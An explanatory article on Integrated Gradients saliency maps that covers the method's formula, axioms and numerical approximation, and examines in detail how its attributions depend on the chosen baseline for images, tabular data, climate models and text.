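# Integrated Gradients' dependence on its baseline, and the randomisation tests of saliency maps

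## What is a saliency map, and how does Integrated Gradients make one?

A saliency map is a picture that shows how much each part of an image mattered to a neural network's output. An image classifier returns a label such as "bird", but the label doesn't show whether the network relied on the bird or on the branch underneath it. A saliency method scores each pixel for its part in the output, and the map displays those scores as brightness or colour. Developers use the maps to look for faults in a network, and the maps are also meant for doctors. In *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks*, for example, Sundararajan, Taly and Yan (2017) laid such scores over a retinal scan to see whether a network that grades diabetic eye disease was responding to the lesions.

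That paper introduced Integrated Gradients (IG), now one of the standard saliency methods. IG compares the image with a second input, the baseline, which represents "nothing there" and is often a plain black image. There are two reasons to doubt the resulting maps. First, IG's scores change when the user picks a different baseline. Second, *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues, 2018) reported that some saliency methods produced nearly the same map after the network's trained weights were replaced with random numbers.

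### Scores, attributions and gradients

A classifier is a function. Its input $x$ is a list of $n$ numbers (three per pixel in a colour image, for red, green and blue), and its output is one number per class. The raw outputs are called logits, and a final step, the softmax, usually converts them into probabilities that add up to 1. Saliency methods explain one class at a time, so $F(x)$ denotes the score of the class being explained, whether logit or probability.

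An attribution is the number a method gives to one input feature for its part in $F(x)$. As Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2024) point out in *Gradient based Feature Attribution in Explainable AI*, there are $n$ unknown attributions and only one prediction, so the credit can be divided in infinitely many ways. A method has to add its own requirements to settle on one. Turning the numbers into a picture involves further decisions. For the maps in *Visualizing the Impact of Feature Attribution Baselines* (2020), an article in the online journal Distill, the attributions are summed over each pixel's three colour channels, stripped of their sign and capped at the 99th percentile so that a few extreme pixels don't wash out the rest.

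The obvious attribution to try first is the gradient, the list of partial derivatives $\partial F/\partial x_i$. Each one measures how fast the score changes when feature $i$ changes slightly and the other features stay fixed. Backpropagation, which is also used to train networks, computes all $n$ of them in a single backward pass.

The trouble with the gradient shows up in a network with one input and one ReLU. (A ReLU, or rectified linear unit, passes positive numbers through unchanged and turns negative ones into zero.) Sundararajan and colleagues use the function

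$$f(x) = 1 - \mathrm{ReLU}(1 - x).$$

Up to $x = 1$, this is $f(x) = x$. Beyond that point the ReLU outputs zero and $f$ stays at 1. With 0 as the baseline and 2 as the input, the output rises from 0 to 1, and since $x$ is the only feature, it must be responsible for the whole rise. But the curve is flat at $x = 2$, so the gradient there is 0, and multiplying it by the input still gives 0.

This flattening is called saturation, and it also occurs in large networks. In *Investigating Saturation Effects in Integrated Gradients*, Miglani, Kokhlikyan and colleagues (2020) faded images in from an all-zero baseline and tracked the logit of the correct class. In Inception-v3, a widely used image classifier, the logit had on average covered 90% of its total rise when the fade was 28% complete. For two other classifiers, ResNet-50 and VGG-19, the figures were 38% and 49%. The gradient at the finished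 image is therefore taken where the score has mostly stopped changing. If $F$ is a probability, the softmax can flatten it further, because it multiplies the gradient of the class's own logit by $p(1-p)$, where $p$ is the predicted probability, and this factor approaches 0 as $p$ approaches 1.

### The formula

IG's answer is to collect gradients along the whole way from the baseline $x'$ to the input $x$:

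$$\mathrm{IG}_i(x) = (x_i - x'_i) \int_0^1 \frac{\partial F\big(x' + \alpha (x - x')\big)}{\partial x_i}\, d\alpha$$

The expression $x' + \alpha(x - x')$ is a point on the straight line between the baseline $x'$ and the input $x$. With a black baseline, it is the input image at a fraction $\alpha$ of its brightness, so $\alpha = 0$ is black and $\alpha = 1$ is the original. The integral averages the gradient for feature $i$ over all the points on this line.

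The factor $x_i - x'_i$ is how far feature $i$ moves as $\alpha$ goes from 0 to 1. Multiplying the slope by this distance gives the change in the score associated with that feature's movement. A feature whose value equals its baseline value therefore gets an attribution of exactly 0, whatever the gradients are.

In the ReLU example, the line from 0 to 2 is $x = 2\alpha$. The gradient is 1 on the first half of the line, where $2\alpha < 1$, and 0 on the second half, so its average is ½. Multiplying by the distance, $2 - 0$, gives an attribution of 1, which is the whole rise in the output.

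For any number of features, IG attributions add up to $F(x) - F(x')$, a property called completeness. This follows from the fundamental theorem of calculus. Summing slope times distance over all features gives the rate at which $F$ changes along the line, and integrating that rate gives the total change. Sundararajan and colleagues required only that $F$ be continuous and differentiable almost everywhere, but Lerma and Lucas (2021), in *Symmetry-Preserving Paths in Integrated Gradients*, observed that this is not enough. Cantor's staircase is a continuous function that climbs from 0 to 1 with a slope of zero almost everywhere, so integrating its slope gives 0 rather than 1. Lerma and Lucas proved completeness under a stronger condition, which ordinary ReLU networks meet. $F$ must be Lipschitz continuous (its steepness has an upper limit) and must have a gradient at almost every point of the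 line itself.

### Computing it

Nobody can solve the integral exactly for a real network, so in practice a sum over $m$ evenly spaced points replaces it:

$$\mathrm{IG}_i(x) \approx (x_i - x'_i)\, \frac{1}{m} \sum_{k=1}^{m} \frac{\partial F\big(x' + \tfrac{k}{m}(x - x')\big)}{\partial x_i}$$

In the ReLU example, the attribution depends on the number of steps, $m$. With $m = 1$, the only point is the input itself, and the attribution is 0, the same failure as before. With $m = 5$, two of the five points fall on the slope, and the attribution is 0.8. With $m = 101$, it is 0.99.

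By completeness, the attributions should add up to $F(x) - F(x')$, so if their total is too far from this, $m$ should be increased. Sundararajan and colleagues recommend this check, and found that 20 to 300 steps usually brought the total within 5%, though a translation network needed 100 to 1,000. Step counts vary widely in later papers too. *Self-Critique and Refinement for Faithful Natural Language Explanations* (2025) tried nine settings on language models and chose 500 steps for Falcon, Llama and Mistral models and 1,000 for Qwen. *Revealing Pathway Interactions in Network Computations with Complete Path Contribution* (2026) reports a gap below 1% with as few as 8 steps, on images of a "3" against a black baseline.

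*A Polynomial Architecture-Attribution Co-Design Framework for Exact Aumann-Shapley Attribution in GNNs* (2026) proves that the completeness gap is exactly the numerical error of the integral for the total. The gap can be small even when individual attributions are wrong, because one pixel's overestimate can cancel another's underestimate. A more careful user would also check whether the individual attributions stop changing as $m$ grows. *Revealing Pathway Interactions* does something similar for the contributions of separate pathways through the network, comparing each one with its value at 512 steps. At 64 steps the errors were at least 100 times smaller than a typical contribution.

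Saturation can still affect an IG map even when the sum has converged well. In the one-input example, the flat half of the line added nothing, but in a network with many inputs, a flat score means only that the features' contributions cancel out, and each can still be large. Miglani and colleagues split IG into the part before the score reached 90% of its rise and the part after. Averaged over 2,500 images, the second part was larger than the first in all three networks (2.5 times as large in Inception-v3), even though it accounted for only a tenth of the change in score. It also looked noisier. Dropping it improved the match between the pixel ranking and the effect of deleting pixels, from 0.25 to 0.28 on their measure for Inception-v3. That gain is modest, and the measure itself fills deleted pixels with zeros, but the broader finding that much of an IG map comes from the part of the line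 where the output hardly changes seems solid.

### The axioms

Why this formula and not some other? Sundararajan and colleagues distrusted experiments as a way to choose between methods. If deleting the top-ranked pixels lowers the score, the pixels may have been important, or the network may simply never have met such a damaged image in training. So they argued from axioms, properties that any reasonable attribution should have:

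- Sensitivity: if the input and the baseline differ in a single feature and have different scores, that feature gets a non-zero attribution. A second half of the axiom covers the opposite case, in which the score does not depend on a feature at all and the feature gets zero.
- Implementation invariance: two networks with the same output for every possible input get the same attributions, however differently their engineers built them.
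- Linearity: if a network's score is a weighted sum of two other networks' scores, its attributions are the same weighted sum of theirs.
- Completeness: the attributions add up to $F(x) - F(x')$.
- Symmetry: if swapping two features never changes the output, and the two have equal values in the input and equal values in the baseline, they get equal attributions.

The plain gradient fails sensitivity, as the ReLU example showed. Implementation invariance rules out a different group of methods, among them DeepLIFT, which passes differences from a reference input backwards through the network layer by layer. Sundararajan and colleagues give two small networks as a test case:

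$$\mathrm{ReLU}\big(\mathrm{ReLU}(x_1) - 1 - \mathrm{ReLU}(x_2)\big) \quad\text{and}\quad \mathrm{ReLU}\big(\mathrm{ReLU}(x_1 - 1) - \mathrm{ReLU}(x_2)\big)$$

The two networks give the same output for every input. At the input (3, 1), with a baseline of (0, 0), IG gives attributions of 1.5 and −0.5 for both. DeepLIFT's standard rule gives 1.5 and −0.5 for the first network but 2 and −1 for the second. Both pairs add up to the correct total of 1, so checking completeness alone would not reveal the difference.

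### What the uniqueness theorem settles

IG satisfies all of these axioms, and the 2017 paper claimed that it is in a sense the only method that does. The argument uses path methods, which integrate gradients along a route from baseline to input. IG takes the straight line. The attributions add up correctly along any route, but the split between features depends on the route. Take $F = x_1 x_2$, going from (0, 0) to (1, 1). Lerma and Lucas note that the attribution to $x_1$ is the area under the route and the attribution to $x_2$ is the area above it. The straight line gives each feature ½, while a route that raises $x_1$ before $x_2$ gives all the credit to $x_2$.

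Two claims by Sundararajan and colleagues are false as stated. The first is that only path methods satisfy implementation invariance, linearity, completeness and the second half of sensitivity. The second is that, among path methods, only the one that uses a straight line preserves symmetry.

The first borrowed a theorem about sharing the cost of a joint project, which assumes that cost never falls as demand rises. A network's score, however, can fall as well as rise. Lundstrom, Huang and Razaviyayn (2022), in *A Rigorous Study of Integrated Gradients Method*, showed that routes which double back can therefore satisfy the axioms, although the borrowed theorem excludes them. They add another axiom to rule these routes out: if the score never decreases on the way from baseline to input, no feature may get a negative attribution. This leaves only routes that never double back and averages over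 such routes.

Lerma and Lucas disproved the second claim. The symmetry axiom applies only when two features have equal values at both ends, so they built a route that is straight in that case and bends in every other. They call this counterexample artificial and see no reason to prefer it. Lundstrom and Razaviyayn (2023), in *Four Axiomatic Characterizations of the Integrated Gradients Attribution Method*, repaired the claim by adding affine scale invariance, under which converting a feature from Fahrenheit to Celsius must not change the attributions. Rescaling every feature to run from 0 to 1 gives all features equal values at both ends. Symmetry then requires them to stay equal along the whole route, which makes it a straight line, and undoing the rescaling keeps it straight.

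This version of the theorem covers only single routes. Averages over many routes can also satisfy the original axioms. The best known is the Shapley value, which switches features from baseline to input one at a time and averages over every possible order. For $\min(x_1, x_2)$ at the input (1, 3) with a zero baseline, IG gives all the credit to $x_1$, the feature that limits the result, while the Shapley value gives ½ to each. Sundararajan and colleagues concede that preferring one answer is "somewhat subjective". Their practical objection is stronger, because a 100 × 100 image has 10,000 pixels, which can be switched in far too many orders to compute them all.

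The axioms don't determine the baseline. They take the input and baseline as given, and the theorem then selects the path between them. In the ReLU example, changing the baseline from 0 to 1 gives an attribution of 0, since $f(1)$ and $f(2)$ are both 1, and this also satisfies the axioms. *Interpretability*, a post by the AI safety organisation Apollo Research, applies IG to the inner layers of networks. It derives the straight-line path from a different requirement, consistency under a change of coordinates, but doesn't determine the baseline either. Apollo Research says it lacks "a good framing for picking the baseline in a principled way". In *Local Additive Feature Attribution*, Sarpong and Commey (2026) list the reference input among five choices that underlie attribution methods, and conclude that no method is free of assumptions.

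### The linear case

For a linear model, $F(x) = b + \sum_i w_i x_i$, the gradient for feature $i$ is the weight $w_i$ at every point. The average along the line is therefore also $w_i$, and

$$\mathrm{IG}_i(x) = w_i (x_i - x'_i).$$

(Adebayo and colleagues print half this value in their own derivation. That is a slip, since the attributions would then add up to only half the change in the score.)

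*Towards better understanding of gradient-based attribution methods for Deep Neural Networks* (Ancona, Öztireli and colleagues, 2017) gives the example of a model that predicts capital in ten years as $1.05\,x_1 + 10\,x_2$, where $x_1$ and $x_2$ are investments of 100,000 and 1,000 dollars. The gradient is 1.05 for the first investment and 10 for the second, which is the right information for deciding where to put the next dollar. IG with a zero baseline gives 105,000 and 10,000, which is how much each investment contributes to the predicted 115,000. The two methods rank the investments in opposite orders. Both rankings are correct, but they measure different things, and saliency maps are rarely labelled with which one they show.

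### The other methods

The plain gradient map shows $\partial F/\partial x_i$. For colour images, the original version takes the largest absolute gradient among a pixel's three channels.

Gradient × Input multiplies each partial derivative by the feature's own value, $x_i \cdot \partial F/\partial x_i$. The IG sum reduces to this product with one step and a zero baseline, so Gradient × Input still has the saturation problem. On a linear model, the two methods give the same attributions if the baseline is zero.

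SmoothGrad makes several copies of the image, adds random Gaussian noise to each, computes a map for each copy and averages the maps. The noise typically has a standard deviation of 10–20% of the range of pixel values, according to *White Box Methods for Explanations of Convolutional Neural Networks* (2021). SmoothGrad can be added to other methods, and *SmoothGrad* (2017) also combines it with IG and with Guided Backpropagation.

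In the backward pass, ordinary backpropagation blocks the signal at any ReLU that was switched off for the image. Guided Backpropagation also sets negative signals to zero at each ReLU, so its result is no longer the gradient of the score. Wang and colleagues note that the method cannot identify features that count against the class.

GradCAM uses the output of the last convolutional layer, a stack of coarse grids that each respond to some visual pattern. It weights each grid by the average gradient of the class score over that grid, adds the weighted grids and keeps only the positive values. Guided GradCAM multiplies the GradCAM map, pixel by pixel, by the Guided Backpropagation map to recover fine detail.

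Layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP) starts from the class score and distributes it backwards through the network. At each layer, it divides each unit's share among the units that feed into it, in proportion to what they contributed. The common ε-rule, one of several rules for this division, adds a small constant to the denominator to avoid dividing by zero. Ancona and colleagues prove that, ignoring this constant, the ε-rule gives the same attributions as Gradient × Input in a network whose only nonlinearities are ReLUs.

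## How far do the attributions depend on the baseline, and when is that a problem?

The axioms don't determine the baseline, so the user has to choose it. A function of two inputs shows how much this choice can change the attributions. The function $f(x_1, x_2) = x_1 x_2$ has an output of 6 at the input (2, 3). If $x_1$ is a price and $x_2$ is the number of units sold, then $f$ is revenue.

With (0, 0) as the baseline, IG follows the line $(2\alpha, 3\alpha)$. The gradient for $x_1$ is $x_2$, which equals $3\alpha$ and averages 1.5 along the line. Since $x_1$ increases by 2, its attribution is $2 \times 1.5 = 3$. The gradient for $x_2$ is $x_1$, which equals $2\alpha$ and averages 1. Since $x_2$ increases by 3, its attribution is $3 \times 1 = 3$.

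If the baseline is moved to (1, 0), the average gradient for $x_1$ is still 1.5, but $x_1$ changes by only 1, so its attribution drops to 1.5. Because $x_1$ now runs from 1 to 2, the average gradient for $x_2$ rises to 1.5 and its attribution to 4.5. With a baseline of (2, 0), $x_1$ doesn't change, so the whole attribution goes to $x_2$, while a baseline of (0, 3) gives it all to $x_1$.

| Baseline | Output at baseline | Attribution to $x_1$ | Attribution to $x_2$ | Total |
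| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| (0, 0) | 0 | 3 | 3 | 6 |
| (1, 0) | 0 | 1.5 | 4.5 | 6 |
| (2, 0) | 0 | 0 | 6 | 6 |
| (0, 3) | 0 | 6 | 0 | 6 |

In general, a baseline of $(c, 0)$ gives $3 - 1.5c$ to $x_1$ and $3 + 1.5c$ to $x_2$. By varying $c$, a user can get any split that adds up to 6, including splits in which one attribution is negative. Completeness holds for all of these splits, so it determines only the total.

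Sundararajan and colleagues advise developers to pick a baseline whose score is near zero, so that the attributions divide up the output itself rather than a difference between two outputs. Every baseline in the table passes that check. Sundararajan and colleagues also say the baseline should contain no signal, which a near-zero score doesn't guarantee. A tiny, carefully designed change to a photo of a microscope can push its "elephant" score to zero, and a map made with that photo as baseline could show traces of the microscope. They accept that an image of random noise meets this second condition as well as a black one does, but prefer black because it may show edges more cleanly. For text they use a vector of zeros, which doesn't correspond to any word, reasoning that training tends to give unimportant words small vectors.

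These rules of thumb are sensible, and they seem to favour (0, 0) in the revenue example. But suppose a shop had revenue of 6 today and none yesterday, with the same price on both days. If the owner wants to know what changed, the right baseline is yesterday's price and sales, (2, 0), and the whole increase should be attributed to sales.

### Features that equal their baseline value

A feature equal to its baseline value gets an attribution of exactly 0, as in the (2, 0) row. A feature close to its baseline value also gets a small attribution, unless the feature's "cumulated gradients", as *Guidelines For The Choice Of The Baseline in XAI Attribution Methods* (2025) calls them, are large enough to make up for the short distance.

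With a black baseline, IG gives black pixels zero attribution, even if they make up the object. *Visualizing the Impact of Feature Attribution Baselines* includes a photo of a killer whale whose black parts stay dark in the map, although the network classifies the photo correctly. If the baseline is another colour, pixels of that colour get zero attribution instead.

The same article gives a medical thought experiment. A model has correctly learned that very low blood sugar is dangerous, and it rates a patient with a blood sugar level of 0 as high risk. IG with an all-zero baseline gives blood sugar an attribution of 0, although a level of 0 would be fatal.

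IG behaves as defined in both cases. The baseline is supposed to represent missingness, the absence of a feature from the input, and an absent feature shouldn't get credit. But a blood sugar reading of 0 is informative, and so is the colour black on a whale. A zero in the map can therefore mean either that the network ignores the feature or that the feature matches the baseline. In the revenue example, price gets 0 under the baseline (2, 0), yet doubling the price at the same sales would double the revenue, and you couldn't tell this from the attributions alone.

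Some other methods also give no attribution to inputs that equal the baseline, and they offer less choice of baseline. Mamalakis, Barnes and Ebert-Uphoff (2022), in *Carefully choose the baseline*, point out that Gradient × Input and LRP in their standard forms assume a baseline of zero, so any input with the value zero gets no attribution. People who use these methods may not realise that they are using a baseline.

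### Shifting every input by a constant

A baseline can also change without anyone deciding to change it. Kindermans, Hooker and colleagues (2017) showed this in *The (Un)reliability of saliency methods* using MNIST, a standard collection of white handwritten digits on black. They trained a small network on images with pixel values from 0 (black) to 1 (white), then built a second network that takes the same images with 1 subtracted from every pixel, so that black is −1 and white is 0.

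The second network needed no training. If $m$ is the shift, $w$ a first-layer unit's weights and $b$ its bias, the shift adds $w^\top m$ to the unit's sum, and lowering the bias by the same amount cancels it:

$$w^\top (x + m) + (b - w^\top m) = w^\top x + b$$

From there on, the two networks do identical arithmetic. They give the same output and gradients for each image, and both reach 98.3% accuracy. Kindermans and colleagues argue that an attribution method should therefore give the same map for both, a requirement they call input invariance.

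The plain gradient and Guided Backpropagation passed the test. Gradient × Input failed because it multiplies the gradient by pixel values that have changed. IG failed with a baseline of zeros but passed with a baseline filled with the lowest pixel value in the data.

Substitution in the IG formula shows that running IG on the shifted network with baseline $x'$ is the same calculation as running it on the original network with baseline $x' - m$. Here $m$ is −1 everywhere, so a baseline of zeros on the shifted network is equivalent to a baseline of ones, a white image, on the original. The digit is therefore compared with black in the original network's map and with white in the shifted network's map, where its pure white strokes get an attribution of exactly 0. If the baseline is instead the lowest pixel value, it moves from 0 to −1 along with the data and is black for both networks.

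On this reading, the result is less damaging to IG than it looks. IG's map changed only when a baseline of zeros came to represent a different image. The mistake was to use zeros without checking what they represent after preprocessing.

Kindermans and colleagues also tried shifts that vary from pixel to pixel. When they added a checkerboard to every image and adjusted the biases to match, the checkerboard appeared in the IG maps for every baseline they tested. This included the lowest pixel value, which is the same for all pixels and so can't follow a pattern. They then used a hand-drawn cat to design a shift that made the cat appear as the explanation for a digit, both in Gradient × Input and in IG with both baselines. They kept the shift within ±0.3 so that the digit stayed visible. Adding the same pattern to the baseline would restore the original IG map, but only someone who knew about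 the shift could do that. Kindermans and colleagues worry more about language and audio models, where a similar change would be harder to notice than a cat in an image.

### How much the baseline matters in practice

Measurements on ordinary networks are more informative than constructed examples, which can make any effect look big. In *Spectral Integrated Gradients for Coarse-to-Fine Feature Attribution*, Kim, Lee and colleagues (2026) compared three baselines using the classifier ResNet18 and 500 photos from ImageNet, a large collection of labelled images. The baselines were all zeros, the mean value of each colour channel, and a blurred copy of the photo.

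Their measure, DiffID, is the score on an insertion test minus the score on a deletion test, so higher is better. The insertion test adds pixels in order of attribution, and a good ranking raises the classifier's confidence quickly. The deletion test removes pixels in the same order, and a good ranking lowers the confidence quickly. Besides IG, Kim and colleagues tested two methods that replace its straight-line path: Guided IG, which changes the pixels with the smallest gradients first, and their own Spectral IG, which brings in the image's coarse structure before its fine detail.

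| Method | Zero baseline | Mean baseline | Blurred baseline |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| IG | 0.156 | 0.272 | 0.304 |
| Guided IG | 0.254 | 0.332 | 0.288 |
| Spectral IG | 0.345 | 0.325 | 0.314 |

Replacing zeros with a blurred copy of the image nearly doubles IG's score, to 0.304. Kim and colleagues' main comparison on the same classifier covers ten methods, most of them attempts to improve on IG. IG with its usual zero baseline scores 0.159 there and comes eighth, but the higher score would put it third. That ranking wouldn't be fair, since some of the other methods would also gain from a new baseline, but it suggests that the choice of baseline can matter about as much as years of work on better paths. The best baseline also differs by method: blurred for IG, mean for Guided IG and zero for Spectral IG.

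DiffID scores the order of the pixels, not how far two maps differ, so two quite different maps could get the same score. Any test that removes pixels also has to replace them with something, and that replacement is itself a choice of baseline. In *Visualizing the Impact of Feature Attribution Baselines*, a blurred baseline did especially well when the test removed pixels by blurring them. Taking the difference between insertion and deletion is meant to cancel out the effect of showing the classifier damaged images, but Kim and colleagues acknowledge that the shape of the removed region can still leak information. They checked their main results with a test designed to reduce that leakage, but the baseline comparison uses only DiffID and one classifier.

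The best evidence on tabular data comes from Haug, Zürn and colleagues (2021), in *On Baselines for Local Feature Attributions*. They ran IG and three other attribution methods with six kinds of baseline on five datasets (motion-sensor readings, card fraud, crime rates in US communities, spam, and defendants' risk of reoffending). They then replaced the highest-ranked features with random noise and measured how much the model's predictions got worse. All four methods were very sensitive to the baseline, and no baseline was best in every case. Two kinds, values drawn uniformly from each feature's range and the most distant possible input, often did little or no better than random. The uniform baseline had done well on images, so a result from one type of data doesn't seem to carry over to another.

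The fraud data were an exception, with all the baselines performing about equally well. A constant baseline also did about as well as one based on typical training data. Haug and colleagues had standardised the continuous features to have a mean of zero, which may explain this, since a baseline of zeros is then close to the average case.

Some studies find much less dependence. Šarčević and Frid (2026), in *Comparing Post-Hoc Explainable AI Methods for Interpreting Black-Box EEG Models*, used IG to rank 19 electrodes by their importance to a network that detects depression from brain recordings. The rankings stayed similar when they changed the baseline. However, they had standardised each channel, so the zero baseline was the average signal. They describe the alternative in their methods as noise with the same mean and variance as the training data, but in their results as a subject-specific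 baseline, so it's unclear which one they compared. They also averaged the absolute attributions over time, recordings and patients before ranking the electrodes. After that much averaging, two baselines with the same mean should give similar rankings. The finding is therefore reassuring about the electrode rankings, but it is little evidence about how far the map for a single recording depends on the baseline.

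*Application of integrated gradients explainability to sociopsychological semantic markers* (2025) reports something similar for a text classifier. The study measured how much the output changes when the top-ranked words are removed and how well the classifier does with only those words, and neither result depended much on the baseline. It used zeros as the baseline, partly because the classifier's output was lowest there. But the output at a baseline can't by itself determine which baseline to use, because baselines with identical outputs can still give different attributions, as the $x_1 x_2$ example shows.

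Changing the baseline has a large effect on IG's attributions when the baselines represent different comparisons, such as a black image and a blurred photo. The effect is small when the baselines are close to each other or when the analyst averages over many inputs, so no single figure describes how much IG depends on its baseline.

### The baseline as a question

The standard defence is that explanations in general depend on a baseline. Someone who asks why a shop took 6 is comparing 6 with some alternative, such as nothing or last week's 5. Sundararajan and colleagues made this point when they introduced IG, writing that people who blame an event on a cause implicitly compare it with what would have happened without that cause. On this view, changing the baseline changes the question, so the attributions should change too.

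The best illustration comes from climate science. Mamalakis and colleagues trained a small network to estimate the average global temperature from a map of one year's surface temperatures, while ignoring natural fluctuations such as El Niño. For the year 2022 in one climate simulation, it predicted 15.4°C. They explained this one prediction with four baselines:

| Baseline | Output at baseline | Sum of attributions | Where the attributions are largest |
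| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| All zeros | about 0°C | 15.4°C | between 55°S and 55°N, and parts of Antarctica |
| Average of 1850–1880 | 14.1°C | 1.3°C | Himalayas, eastern Asia, the Americas, Southern Ocean, northern Pacific |
| The year 2025 | 15.7°C | −0.3°C | northern Pacific, Southern Ocean |
| Average of 2070–2100 | 18.0°C | −2.6°C | Himalayas, eastern Asia, North America, Southern Ocean, northern Pacific |

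Each row corresponds to a question a scientist might ask. With the zero baseline, the question is why the Earth isn't at freezing point, and the answer is mostly the heat stored in the tropics and subtropics. With the 1850–1880 baseline, it is what made 2022 warmer than the nineteenth century, and the Himalayas matter a great deal, although they hardly stand out in the first map. The simulated 2025 had a strong El Niño pattern in the tropical Pacific, but the map for the 2025 comparison doesn't highlight it, which suggests that the network has learned to disregard it as intended.

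Mamalakis and colleagues repeated all this with Deep SHAP, a method that approximates Shapley values. The maps again changed with the baseline, but the two methods produced almost identical maps when given the same one. They therefore warn against comparing methods that use different baselines, since changing the baseline changes the question being answered and can make the methods appear to disagree. The network was small and close to linear, so the methods may agree less closely on larger ones.

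The defence also holds for models that are easy to understand. In a linear model, the attribution to feature $i$ is $w_i(x_i - x'_i)$, which depends on the baseline $x'$ even though the weights can be read directly. So the dependence can't come from IG failing to capture how a complicated network works.

This defence seems right, within limits. It works well for the climate network because the alternative baselines are real years and periods, and because the paper states which one each map uses. Much of the defence fails when those conditions aren't met.

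### When the dependence does harm

The most common problem is probably an unreported default baseline. Mamalakis and colleagues write that in geoscience papers using these methods the baseline is "typically not discussed at all". Sarpong and Commey note that many gradient implementations use zeros. *XAI-Units* (2025), a benchmark that compares attributions with known correct answers, also calculates those answers from a zero baseline unless it specifies otherwise, because people typically consider zero neutral. If readers don't know the baseline, the contrast defence doesn't help, because they can't tell what the input is being compared with.

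Zero is often not neutral, either. Haug and colleagues give the example of a feature whose values 0, 1, 2 and 3 are codes for four categories. A zero baseline compares every case with the first category only because that category was coded as 0. Higgs, Jones and colleagues (2026), in *Explainable AI for Geoscientific Regression*, describe a similar problem in the Lorenz-63 system, three equations that serve as a standard model of chaotic weather. In the original coordinates, the all-zero state is one the system never visits once it has settled down, but after standardisation zero is the average state, so the same baseline gives a different comparison.

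Stating the baseline fixes this, and Sarpong and Commey want studies to publish their assumptions along with the heatmap. But a stated baseline can still be arbitrary, since a photo of a goldfinch, for example, has no obvious natural alternative. Mamalakis and colleagues think classification needs only one baseline, because the list of classes already supplies the contrast between a goldfinch and any other class. The baseline should then carry no information and make every class equally likely. This agrees with the advice to look for a near-zero score when there are 1,000 classes, since each would get a probability of 0.001, but not when there are two and each would get 0.5. Even when both criteria can be met, a black image, a grey one and one filled with noise might all qualify, and each leads to a different map. Higgs and colleagues see the same ambiguity in forecasting, where the long-term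 average for the day, a reference forecast or another run of the same model could each be a reasonable comparison. Averaging over many baselines, as several methods surveyed in *FRInGe* (2026) do, makes the result depend less on any one of them, but the user still has to decide which ones to average over.

Where several baselines are defensible, an analyst can try them all and publish the most convenient map. A feature whose value matches the baseline gets an attribution of exactly 0, so a lender who wants to show that an applicant's postcode played no part in a refusal can choose a baseline with the same postcode. The attributions will still sum to the difference between the model's outputs for the applicant and the baseline. This can also happen by accident. If a model codes a defendant's sex as 0 or 1 and the analyst uses a zero baseline, sex gets an attribution of 0 for everyone coded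 0, however heavily the model relies on it. An auditor who checks only those defendants would find no sign in the attributions that the model uses sex.

The choice of baseline also affects research on the methods themselves. In Kim and colleagues' results, Spectral IG beats IG by 0.189 with a zero baseline and by 0.010 with a blurred one. They used zeros in their main comparison because that is standard practice, and published the other results in an appendix. A reader who saw only one of these two results would judge the new method's improvement very differently from a reader who saw only the other.

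The last kind of harm can occur even when the baseline is well chosen and disclosed. IG takes its gradients at points between the baseline and the input, which may be unlike anything in the network's training data. The midpoint between a photo and a black image is a fairly ordinary darker photo, but the midpoint between two different photos is a double exposure. Higgs and colleagues warn that the line between two physically possible states of the atmosphere can pass through impossible ones, where the gradients may be unrealistic. Sundararajan and colleagues' objection to pixel-deletion tests applies equally to the intermediate images in their own method. How much this matters depends on the network. For a linear model the gradient is the same everywhere, so the route makes no difference. For a large image classifier, readers who know the baseline know what the comparison was, but not whether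 the network behaved sensibly on the images in between.

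## Which baselines have been proposed, and can one be shown to be best?

Researchers have proposed at least eight kinds of baseline for images alone, but nobody has shown that one of them is best in general. The correct attributions for a real network are unknown, so they can't be used to judge a baseline. The usual test of a saliency map deletes pixels, which means replacing them with baseline values, so using it to compare baselines is circular.

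### Baselines for images

The first six rows of this table follow *Visualizing the Impact of Feature Attribution Baselines*. *Guidelines For The Choice Of The Baseline in XAI Attribution Methods* recommends the neutral input, and Sarpong and Commey mention baselines from a chosen class.

| Baseline | How to make it | What "missing" means | Typical failure |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Constant colour | Set every pixel to one value, usually black | The pixel has that colour | Pixels of that colour get zero |
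| Maximum distance | Move each value to the farther end of its range | The pixel is as different as possible | The baseline still shows the picture, as a harsh negative |
| Blur | Smooth the image | Fine detail is gone | Pixels that resemble their neighbours get little credit |
| Uniform noise | Draw each value at random from the full range | The value could be anything | Chance matches leave specks in the map |
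| Gaussian noise | Add random noise to the image itself | The value is known only roughly | The baseline can stay very close to the input |
| Training data | Use other images from the training set | The value is unknown but typical of the data | The images halfway along the line are double exposures |
| Neutral input | Find an input that gives every class the same score | There is no evidence for any class | Many inputs qualify, and they give different maps |
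| Opposite class | Use an example of another class | The features of the first class are absent | The map depends on which example the user picks |

The maximum-distance baseline is meant to stop pixels from getting zero attribution just because they match the baseline. If values run from 0 to 1, a value of 0.2 becomes 1 and a value of 0.9 becomes 0, so every value moves by at least half the range. But this baseline contains a lot of information about the original image, so it is hard to describe as an absence of input.

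A blurred image comes closer to what people mean by missing information, but blurring removes only some of the information. Blurring hardly changes a pixel in the middle of a clear sky, so that pixel will usually get a small attribution even if the network relies on blue sky to recognise aeroplanes.

A Gaussian baseline $x'$ is the input $x$ plus random noise $\epsilon$. In a linear model with weights $w_i$, the attribution to feature $i$ is then $w_i(x_i - x'_i) = -w_i \epsilon_i$, so its sign depends on the noise. Averaging over many draws doesn't help. The baselines are centred on the input, so the average attribution is zero for every feature, apart from the effect of keeping pixel values within their valid range.

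A neutral baseline is easiest to defend when someone can check that it is neutral. *WOMBAT* (2026), a benchmark for explanations of molecule classifiers, uses 14 networks that detect known patterns. It justifies its all-zero baseline on the grounds that all 14 networks predict "no pattern" when every feature is zero.

Other fields have their own versions of missingness. For brain recordings, Šarčević and Frid treat zeros as the complete absence of a signal, while noise with realistic statistics keeps the signal's general character but destroys its patterns over time. In particle physics, according to *FRInGe*, Bardhan and colleagues got more meaningful attributions by averaging over background events than by using zeros. Background events contain nothing of interest but actually occur, as earlier years do in climate science.

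### Text and inner activations

A language model converts each token (a word or part of a word) into a list of numbers called an embedding, and IG works on those numbers. The simplest baseline sets them all to zero. For a translation network, Sundararajan and colleagues zeroed every embedding except those marking the start and end of the sentence, so the baseline represented an empty sentence. Another option is the embedding of the padding token, which fills out short texts to a fixed length. Unlike zeros, this embedding usually appears in training, but the model may have learned to ignore it, and the points between it and a real word's embedding still don't correspond to any text.

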